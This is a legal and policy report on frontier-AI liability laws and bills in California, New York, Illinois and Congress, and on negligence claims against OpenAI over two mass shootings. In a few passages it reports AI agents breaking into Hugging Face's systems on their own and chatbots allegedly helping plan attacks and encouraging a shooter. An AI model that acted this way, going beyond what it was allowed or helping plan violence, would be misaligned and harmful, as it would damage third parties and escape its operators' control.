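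*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original provisions with a close copy of SB 53, dropping the release ban and the test for other people's crimes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. Some sources still give the old figures, including Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), which reproduces the old penalty section. The new section, New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), has the lower figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

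New York tightened some of California's terms. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Large developers will fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the law and can consider additional reporting requirements. The final act has no whistleblower protections, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out, whereas SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety incidents and report serious dangers.

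The amended act also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person is responsible for a harm. In a misuse case that person would usually be the user. The original act would have given courts a test for when a developer shares responsibility for a user's crime, and the amended one leaves that question to ordinary law.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies its main addition as a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. As passed by the legislature, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53 and the same fines as New York's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor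 begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. Under the audit provisions, the attorney general also gets only the redacted version.

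These audits should catch a developer that ignores its own plan, but they are less likely to catch a bad plan. The auditor reports on whether the developer complied with the act, and the act lets the developer choose its own thresholds and precautions, so a developer that promised very little could still pass.

### Auditors, but no shield from lawsuits

California considered auditing separately in SB 813. The 2025 version would have let private bodies certify AI systems. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, certification might have given developers a legal presumption that protected them from liability in lawsuits over a certified model. A rule like this, which limits claims against a developer that meets stated conditions, is called a liability shield.

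The final act has no such shield. Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set rules for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a developer that passed an audit can cite it and still lose. A court also cannot hold a developer liable under this act merely because it failed to meet one of the standards.

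Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. The two acts may help produce the auditors that Illinois will need from 2028. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, addresses how far the law should limit developers' liability, which neither act settles.

The table compares the three laws on developers with SB 813, which mainly concerns auditors.

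| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plan and audit from 1 January 2028 | Agency must set up the scheme by 1 January 2028 |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Same | Same | None |
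| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Auditors that seek state designation |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours; yearly independent audit | Meet the agency's criteria; report yearly |
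| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | No fine; the agency can end the designation |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for filing failures | Attorney general; the state emergency agency for filing failures | Government Operations Agency |
| Can victims sue under it? | No, but ordinary claims survive | No, but ordinary claims survive | No, but ordinary claims survive | No, but an audit can be evidence in an ordinary claim |

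### A safety plan as evidence

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all state that their duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies. Victims can therefore still sue a developer for negligence (failure to take reasonable care) and use its published documents against it.

Suppose a developer publishes a plan to filter biology questions in any model able to give expert-level help with pathogens. It then releases such a model without the filter, and a user makes a weapon with the model's help. The plan shows that the company foresaw this kind of attack, so it can hardly argue that nobody could have expected it. The plan also shows that the company knew of a precaution and thought it practical. Lawyers for the victims' families could then compare the plan with those other developers have published and ask why competitors kept their filters on.

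Plaintiffs could also seek the unredacted documents, since parties to an American lawsuit can generally demand relevant documents from each other. A developer that redacts a document must keep the full text for five years, and in Illinois it must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years after that. These rules make it more likely that the evidence will still exist when a case begins.

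This helps victims but doesn't guarantee that they will win. Courts generally treat a company's own rules as evidence of what care required, not as the legal standard itself, partly because companies would otherwise have a reason to write fewer rules. The families would still have to show that the developer owed them a duty and that the filter would probably have stopped this user. A cautious lawyer who anticipates such suits may also advise the company to promise less. California leaves a lot of room for vague wording by requiring the plan to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York leaves less by requiring it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them.

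### Whether disclosure is enough

The argument for disclosure begins with the fact that developers know more than officials do. The California legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. If every large developer has to publish its plan, officials can compare precautions before making any of them mandatory. This also fits Newsom's demand for rules based on evidence.

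Publication also makes a voluntary promise binding. A company that quietly drops a published safeguard to keep up with a competitor breaks the law. In California and Illinois, the employees who handle these risks are legally protected if they report it. Publication and these protections both make it more likely that someone will find out.

Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of Illinois's SB 315, compared it to the safeguards that governments built for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. The comparison is too generous, because governments set minimum safety standards for cars and aircraft, while SB 315 sets none for the models themselves.

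The argument that disclosure leaves incentives unchanged is financial. Under these laws, a developer that never promised the hypothetical $20 million-a-year safeguard described earlier breaks no rule by leaving it out. If it had promised the safeguard, it could amend its plan. If it broke the promise instead, the first fine would be at most $1 million, a twentieth of what it saved in a year. An attorney general might count several violations, but it would take 20 at California's maximum for the fines alone to make the safeguard worth buying.

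Disclosure can also work through customers, as when diners avoid a restaurant with a poor hygiene rating. But most people who would die in a pathogen release are not choosing between AI models, and customers who are choosing may prefer the model that refuses less. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. They may have done so because it costs them little, or equally because they wanted competitors to meet a standard they already met.

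The sceptics are right about the fines. The laws' effect on a developer's incentives probably depends on what others, especially the courts, do with the information, since a single negligence judgment after a mass-casualty attack could exceed every fine in the table. It therefore matters that all three laws left ordinary claims alone and that SB 813 lost its liability shield.

Evidence from enforcement will take time. Of the three states' attorneys general, only California's could already have sued, because the New York and Illinois acts are not yet in effect. In January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must begin reporting on incidents, and the state's attorney general must begin reporting on employees' complaints. Both will publish only anonymised totals, so the reports will not identify the developers involved.

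## Bills that would narrow or widen developers' liability

The three state laws leave victims' lawsuits to ordinary law, and courts have not yet decided how far it makes developers liable for users' attacks. Some legislators want to settle the question by statute. An Illinois bill would protect developers from most claims over the largest attacks, while several proposals in Congress would give victims and prosecutors new claims against developers. The Illinois bill stalled in May 2026, and in mid-October The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law.

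### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause "intentionally or recklessly", provided that it published a safety protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a transparency report at release. It would not require developers to publish anything. Illinois instead enacted the similarly titled SB 315, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and fines those that don't.

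Recklessness means, roughly, going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk. A developer that should have known of a risk but never looked for it is only negligent, so it would keep the shield. Negligence is usually easier to prove than recklessness, so the bill would take away the claim victims had the best chance of winning.

A critical harm in SB 3444 is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled in one of two ways:

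- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- through conduct that has no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing, whereas SB 1047 required both.

The first item covers a user's deliberate attack, and the second mostly covers a system's own conduct. Like SB 53, the bill does not cover hackers who direct every step of an attack or bombers who use conventional explosives. In a bill that shields developers from liability, such gaps favour victims, who could still sue the developer for negligence.

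Under the threshold of 100, a developer's expected liability would rise with the number of victims and then fall almost to nothing at the hundredth. If a user made a pathogen with a model's help and it killed 99 people without seriously injuring anyone else, the families could sue the developer for negligence, but if it killed 100, none of them could.

The conditions for the shield are easy to meet. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of how the developer tests for critical harms, which risk thresholds it uses, how it reduces the risks and how it would monitor the model after release. The developer must state "whether and how" it uses outside assessors, so it could state that it uses none. It also chooses the thresholds and may redact trade secrets and other proprietary information.

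Several clauses loosen the conditions further. Developers have to follow their protocols only "prior to the release", so one that promised to monitor for weapons requests and stopped after release might keep its protection, unless a court found that reckless. A developer that foresees no material difference between a new model and one it has already evaluated doesn't need the documents. A developer with a comparable protocol can also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency test its models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Read literally, the text treats either route as satisfying the whole main clause, including the condition that the developer was not reckless. A court would probably decide that these routes replace only the required documents, but a company facing billions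 in damages would surely argue otherwise.

Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework also counts, so a developer that already complied with California's SB 53 could probably have qualified for the Illinois liability shield without doing anything new.

OpenAI supported the bill. Its spokesperson argued that the bill's approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). The company also hoped that state laws would shape a national framework. Before supporting this bill, OpenAI had mostly opposed bills that could have made AI companies liable, according to a Wired article excerpted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026).

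Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the protection, because reckless developers would still be liable, as would careless ones whose models did less damage. But the description is close to accurate for an attack with a biological weapon that killed thousands. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and incident reports and create liability for certain harms to children.

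Two law professors whom Munis interviewed were equally critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that the law usually ignores a company's state of mind when its activity is highly dangerous, so a test of intent or recklessness holds developers to a very low standard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". He was not a neutral judge, since he had worked with legislators in other states on bills to increase developers' liability, but the text supports his point about how little the bill requires in return.

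The Secure AI project, an advocacy group, told Wired that 90 percent of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Few people would favour an exemption described so simply, and the figure is little evidence of how they would view one with conditions.

The bill never came to a committee vote. The state Senate extended its committee deadline three times and on 22 May returned it to the Assignments Committee, where bills wait to be sent elsewhere, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, BillTrack50 still listed that as the last action. Lawmakers can technically revive SB 3444 until the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

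### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The federal bill, which is separate from New York's RAISE Act, would protect a developer from civil liability when "learned professionals" such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use its system in their work. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) described it as the first stand-alone bill to offer liability protection in exchange for disclosure.

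The developer would have to publish and maintain a model card, which describes how a system performs, and a model specification, which describes how its maker wants it to behave. According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, the developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. SB 3444 is less strict, since it lets a developer withhold anything proprietary.

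Senator Lummis denied that the RISE Act creates blanket immunity in a press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). She argued that professionals should verify an AI system's output and stand behind their advice. That makes sense for a doctor who can check a dosage, but it has almost no bearing on misuse, because the bill's liability shield covers errors in professional services and a terrorist isn't providing one. According to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, the bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026.

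### Whether a shield buys safety

Supporters of a liability shield propose that the public give up some lawsuits in exchange for safer or better-documented models. SB 3444 is a poor trade because SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish much the same documents, and Illinois later required them without giving up any lawsuits.

The shield would also weaken developers' incentive to take care. The hypothetical $20 million safeguard was worth buying for a developer that expected to pay for half of all attacks. If SB 3444 covers the attack and victims can prove recklessness only one time in ten, the safeguard would save the developer only $5 million a year, so the developer would leave it out.

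The shield's recklessness requirement would also give a developer worried about liability a reason not to test its models thoroughly. A developer that tests thoroughly, finds that its model can guide a novice through making a weapon, and releases it anyway looks reckless, while one that runs only the modest tests in its protocol has no incriminating results on file.

Legislators could write a better shield by protecting only developers whose safeguards had survived outsiders' attempts to break them. Companies would then know in advance what they had to do, whereas under a negligence rule they often find out only years after the event. The protection might also persuade a company to release a model useful for vaccine research that it would otherwise hold back. The federal testing clause in SB 3444 comes closest to this, but the developer only has to let the agency test its models, and nothing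 in the bill requires it to fix the problems the agency finds.

Even a well-designed liability shield would be worth only as much as the lawsuits it blocks. A board that thinks no court will ever make the company pay therefore has no reason to qualify for one. Developers with such boards most need an incentive to be careful, because those that expect to pay already have one.

### The AI LEAD Act

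Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI systems to toy cars, noting that parents can sue the maker if a defective one injures their child. The sponsors were thinking mainly of chatbots that harm children, but the text of U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025) covers almost any AI system and harms of any size.

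The bill would let individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court. They would have to prove careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable for such a defect, meaning liable even if they had taken every possible care. A state liability shield like SB 3444 could not block these claims, because a state cannot cancel a federal right to sue. According to LegiPlex, the bill would override conflicting state laws but let states adopt stronger protections.

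The AI LEAD Act reaches deliberate misuse through its definition of a dangerous defect, which covers products that are unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". After GAO obtained attack plans from four chatbots, a developer would struggle to argue that violent misuse is unforeseeable. But the victim must also show that the defect was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to assign responsibility. The developer would argue that the attacker's crime came between the defect and the harm. The AI LEAD Act has no test for this situation, though New York's original RAISE Act did.

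The bill also makes attackers liable. A "deployer" includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes, and a deployer who intentionally misuses one is liable as if they were its developer. This adds little by itself, because families can already sue an attacker, who seldom has much money. It could even reduce what families collect. If the developer and deployer are both at fault, each may be "jointly and severally liable", which normally lets victims recover everything from whichever defendant can pay, but the bill limits this to "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". If a jury blamed the attacker for nine-tenths of a $20 billion loss, the developer might owe only $2 billion, and the families would probably never collect the rest.

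The bill's rule on altered models is more favourable to victims. A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but a change counts as one only if the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate it. A company that publishes a model's weights can easily anticipate that somebody will train the model to stop refusing requests, so it would struggle to use the exception in the earlier example, in which a fine-tuned copy helped to kill 2,000 people.

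If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction, the deployer can be liable in its place. An intermediary like the one that passed refused biology prompts to more permissive models could therefore be liable if the maker of those models were abroad and the intermediary were within the court's jurisdiction. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

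Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The National Law Review noted that the act would apply to suits filed after its passage even over earlier harm, which also raises a question of fairness. A company can't go back and add a safeguard to a model it released two years ago, so that part of the bill would compensate victims without deterring anyone. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as "Introduced" in late August 2026.

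In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft with very similar rules, whose full title spells out TRUMP AMERICA AI. Developers would face negligence, warranty and strict liability claims, and deployers who intentionally misuse a system would be liable as if they had developed it (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). The draft would also repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, and override certain state AI rules. Blackburn had not formally introduced it by 24 March.

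### Bills about agents

The autumn proposals respond instead to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) breaking into other people's computers. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's agents could commit a break-in without anyone at the company intending one. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that having to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit such laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He urged Congress to make developers strictly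 liable.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced their AI Agent Accountability Act the next day. It goes less far than Ohm suggested. MeriTalk reported two standards:

- An operator, the person or business that runs an agent, would be liable under the hacking law for knowingly running one that recklessly causes damage or loss.
- A developer would be liable, criminally as well as civilly, if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards.

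The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers that commit or attempt a hacking offence. Existing law also lets victims who lose at least $5,000 sue hackers, and this right might extend to victims of AI agents.

Developers could rarely deny knowledge, since large ones test their models for hacking ability and, in California, must publish summaries of their risk assessments. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. "Had reason to know" is close to ordinary carelessness, which is an unusually low standard for a crime. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to face prison under it.

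A user who orders an agent to hack into a hospital already commits a crime. The bill would add a possible charge against the developer, because the developer's duty to install safeguards doesn't seem to depend on whether the agent disobeyed its user or obeyed a criminal. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help victims of a pathogen.

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compared the proposal to making a carmaker pay when robbers use its car to get away. Anthropic's answer to the laptop comparison also applies here, because a developer can train an agent to refuse a criminal. The comparison fails when the agent breaks in on its own, because no criminal is using it. The article's example, a group of hackers in China, also shows why legislators consider holding someone other than the attacker liable, since an American court can't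 easily reach hackers there.

A week after Hawley and Murphy, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties matter here because victims of an attack have usually never been the developer's customers. The draft focuses on what agents do, so it is more relevant to a cyberattack that an agent carries out than to a chatbot that explains how to grow a virus.

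The table sets these proposals side by side.

| Proposal | Who could sue whom | Standard | Deliberate misuse? | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Bars most claims against developers | Liable only if intentional or reckless | Yes, for attacks with the listed weapons | Back in Assignments Committee, May 2026 |
| RISE Act | Bars claims against developers over professionals' use | Immune if it publishes the required documents | No, only errors | Senate committee, June 2026 |
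| AI LEAD Act | Victims and attorneys general against developers and deployers | Negligence, warranty, strict liability for defects | Yes, if foreseeable and a proximate cause | Introduced; no further by August 2026 |
| Trump America AI Act | Claimants against developers and deployers | Much the same | Yes, deployers who misuse a system are liable | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Prosecutors and attorneys general against operators and developers; perhaps victims | Recklessness for operators; missing safeguards for developers | Hacking only | Announced October 2026 |
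| CLAIM Act | Third parties against developers | Easier to sue than now | Mainly agents' conduct | Draft, October 2026 |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. RedState doubted that a liability bill would advance so late in the term.

### Whether wider liability buys safety

Hawley told the subcommittee that if companies knew they would be liable for their agents, "maybe they pay a little bit more attention" to how they train them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. This modest claim is probably correct, since even a small increase in the chance of paying damages can make a safeguard worth its cost.

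How far a bill raises that chance depends on which obstacle it removes. The AI Agent Accountability Act removes the need to prove that a company intended a break-in, which is the main obstacle after an incident like the Hugging Face breach. In a case about a biological weapon, the main obstacles are proving that the model made a difference and overcoming the objection that somebody else committed the murder. The AI LEAD Act lets victims sue in federal court but removes neither obstacle. The wider liability in these bills should therefore do more to deter hacking by agents than mass killing by users.

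Republicans on the subcommittee mostly worried about falling behind China. Liability raises costs for American developers, and collecting a judgment from a foreign developer is harder. The AI LEAD Act tries to reduce this disparity by requiring foreign providers to register a legal agent in the United States, but someone who downloads a foreign model's weights can run the model without a provider. The China objection is a reason to expect less from liability alone, since an attacker can switch models, but it is a weaker reason to exempt the companies whose models would help an attacker most.

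At the same hearing, Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked for more public information about models' abilities, safeguards and failures. He presented this as a way for others to learn, but victims who sue need it too, because they can't prove that better safeguards would have stopped an agent if they can't find out what it did.

### Federal rules in place of state rules

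Congress could also change developers' exposure by overriding state law. On 16 October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review them regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

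The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, so a model could not be blocked for giving expert help with nerve gas. California's definition of catastrophic risk does include chemical weapons. Only the Commerce Department could block or suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

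That last rule would benefit Anthropic, which the government forced to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to The Straits Times. It would also protect any developer from a hasty or politically motivated order. But it would delay action, because the department would have to assemble evidence and convince a judge while the model stayed available. Still, the draft would let the government stop a dangerous release, which SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do not.

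In exchange, the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", so its position is consistent only if its draft counts as strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading AI companies had done. He also called it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill that House members introduced in the summer.

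The overrides that Baker Botts lists cover regulation but not negligence or product liability, so victims could probably still sue under state law. They could cite federal safety plans and evaluators' findings in place of the state documents. Baker Botts described the text in early November as an early, private draft, and one added sentence about state "liability" could change whether victims can sue.

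A discussion draft from June, which Trahan wrote with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, is more explicit. According to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), it would suspend state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but preserve state laws of general application and state authority over models from deployment onwards. A state might therefore lose the power to require developers to remove dangerous biology from a model's training data, but after a misuse, a victim's family could still argue in state court that a careful company would have removed it. Public Citizen and the labour federation AFL-CIO were among the groups that quickly questioned the override of state laws.

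## Negligence: when a developer answers for a user's crime

Victims can still bring their ordinary claims, so a developer's liability for a user's attack depends mostly on negligence law. A plaintiff has to establish five things: that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach was a cause in fact of the injury, that it was also a proximate cause, and that the injury brought losses a court can compensate. A judge can dismiss the case before the developer has handed over any documents if the complaint would fail even with all its allegations taken as true.

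Two groups of lawsuits against OpenAI, filed after mass shootings, are testing these rules. As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on the merits in either group.

### The shootings and the suits

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Global News reported 27 injured. Complaints against OpenAI allege that its automated system flagged her ChatGPT account about eight months before the attack for "gun violence activity and attack planning", and that a safety team recommended sending the chats to the police. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reported the plaintiffs' claim that company leaders vetoed the referral and closed the account instead.

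OpenAI agrees that it closed Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and did not call the police. It says the case did not meet its threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. After the closure, Van Rootselaar opened a second account. Families, survivors, the province and the school district have filed 41 suits, which Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is handling in the federal court for Northern California.

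The Florida State University shooting in April 2025 killed two people and wounded five. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, was a student there. The family of Tiru Chabba, who was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. WLRN's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT role* (2026) reported that Ikner had asked ChatGPT how many victims it would take to make the news and when the student union was busiest, and that he consulted it in his car just before the attack. The complaint also alleges that the chatbot "inflamed and encouraged" his delusions. In August a survivor also sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

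The two groups differ in what OpenAI allegedly knew. In Tumbler Ridge, employees allegedly read the chats and recognised a threat. The Chabba complaint instead argues that the conversations would have alarmed "any thinking human" and that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" or was never designed to.

### Duty

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites this rule from the Restatement, a summary of American case law that judges often follow. Another old rule is that people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from a third person. Much of the dispute in these cases is over which rule applies. A family's claim about what ChatGPT told a killer concerns OpenAI's own conduct, while a claim that OpenAI should have called the police would require it to protect strangers, and so needs an exception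 to the second rule.

The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court case. A Berkeley student told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, whom he did not name but who was easy to identify. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. It based this duty on the therapist's special relationship with the patient.

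Mark Stacey, whose wife was among the Tumbler Ridge victims, invoked this duty in October. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). That is true, but a court could still extend the reasoning to a company that has private knowledge of a danger and can easily act on it, which is how the plaintiffs describe OpenAI in June 2025. A better reply is that a broad duty would have OpenAI report a great many harmless people. A therapist knows a patient from hours of conversation, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom write violent fiction. This objection is much weaker where the company's own reviewers had already picked out an account and judged the threat credible.

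California has also narrowed *Tarasoff* in a way that matters for mass attacks. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a young offender who said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he did. The court that decided *Tarasoff* found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened anyone identifiable. According to Infobae, OpenAI points out that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Someone planning to release a pathogen may have no particular victim in mind. But a company can call the police without knowing who the victim will be, and the Tumbler Ridge families say OpenAI failed to do so.

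*Tarasoff* is even weaker in Florida, where an appeals court declined to adopt it in 1991. The Florida families therefore have more reason to base their case on the chatbot's responses.

The fertiliser cases are an obstacle to that kind of claim. In February 1993 terrorists killed six people by detonating a bomb made partly from fertiliser under the World Trade Center. The Port Authority, which owned the buildings, sued the manufacturers. It alleged that they could have made ammonium nitrate fertiliser impossible to detonate, at a nominal cost, with a process patented in 1968 and free to use since 1985. In *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp* (Roth, 1999), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit. It held that the makers of a raw material that is harmless in itself had no duty to stop buyers from turning it into something dangerous, or to prevent a criminal misuse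 "entirely foreign" to its purpose.

A developer would argue that text is a raw material too, since it hurts nobody until someone acts on it. That argument seems weak for a chatbot that supplies a finished attack plan, because the user has nothing left to alter. It is much stronger when someone downloads a model's weights and trains the refusals away. Roth relied on *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), in which New York's highest court excused the maker of a machine whose safety guards had been removed, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Refusal training is much the same kind of safety guard. In New York, the developer in the earlier example of a cheaply modified model would therefore have a strong defence, though the AI LEAD Act would largely remove it.

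### Breach and the Hand formula

If there is a duty, the plaintiff must show that the developer fell short of it. Judge Learned Hand gave the usual test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the man who should have been on board was away. He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the injury, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. An owner who leaves out a precaution is careless if

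B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, so P has to be the size of the reduction. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $50 million a year and the attack it guards against would kill 10,000 people. At $13 million per death, close to the value the US Department of Transportation uses to assess safety measures, L is $130 billion.

- If the safeguard cuts the yearly chance of the attack by 1 in 1,000, it prevents $130 million of expected harm a year. That is more than it costs, so leaving it out is a breach.
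- If it cuts the chance by 1 in 10,000, it prevents only $13 million, and leaving it out is no breach.

The answer changes at about 1 in 2,600, and nobody can estimate the risk of an unprecedented attack that precisely. Each side would hire an expert whose estimate supported its case. The death toll matters just as much. With 40,000 deaths instead of 10,000, even the less effective safeguard would be worth its price. B also includes costs to people other than the developer. If the safeguard blocked vaccine researchers from work worth another $100 million a year, B would be $150 million, and the developer would not be negligent for omitting even the more effective version.

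Judges seldom give jurors this formula. They ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, and jurors look at what other companies do. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey of the research institute RAND, concludes that developers may greatly increase their exposure to liability if they don't follow the industry's leading safety practices, such as rigorous testing and strong safeguards against misuse. Following common industry practice isn't a complete defence, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radios, although most tugs didn't carry them, because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

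The formula makes a stronger case against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge than it would if the safeguard were expensive. Eight deaths at $13 million each come to $104 million. An invented and probably generous figure of $10,000 per police referral would cover staff, police time and the harm to customers who turn out to be innocent. At that cost, referrals would be worth making if more than about one in 10,400 prevented an attack like this. That rate should cover every account that looked like the shooter's in June 2025, because hindsight makes hers look obvious. The reviewers' alleged recommendation matters so much because it is evidence of how dangerous the account looked at the time.

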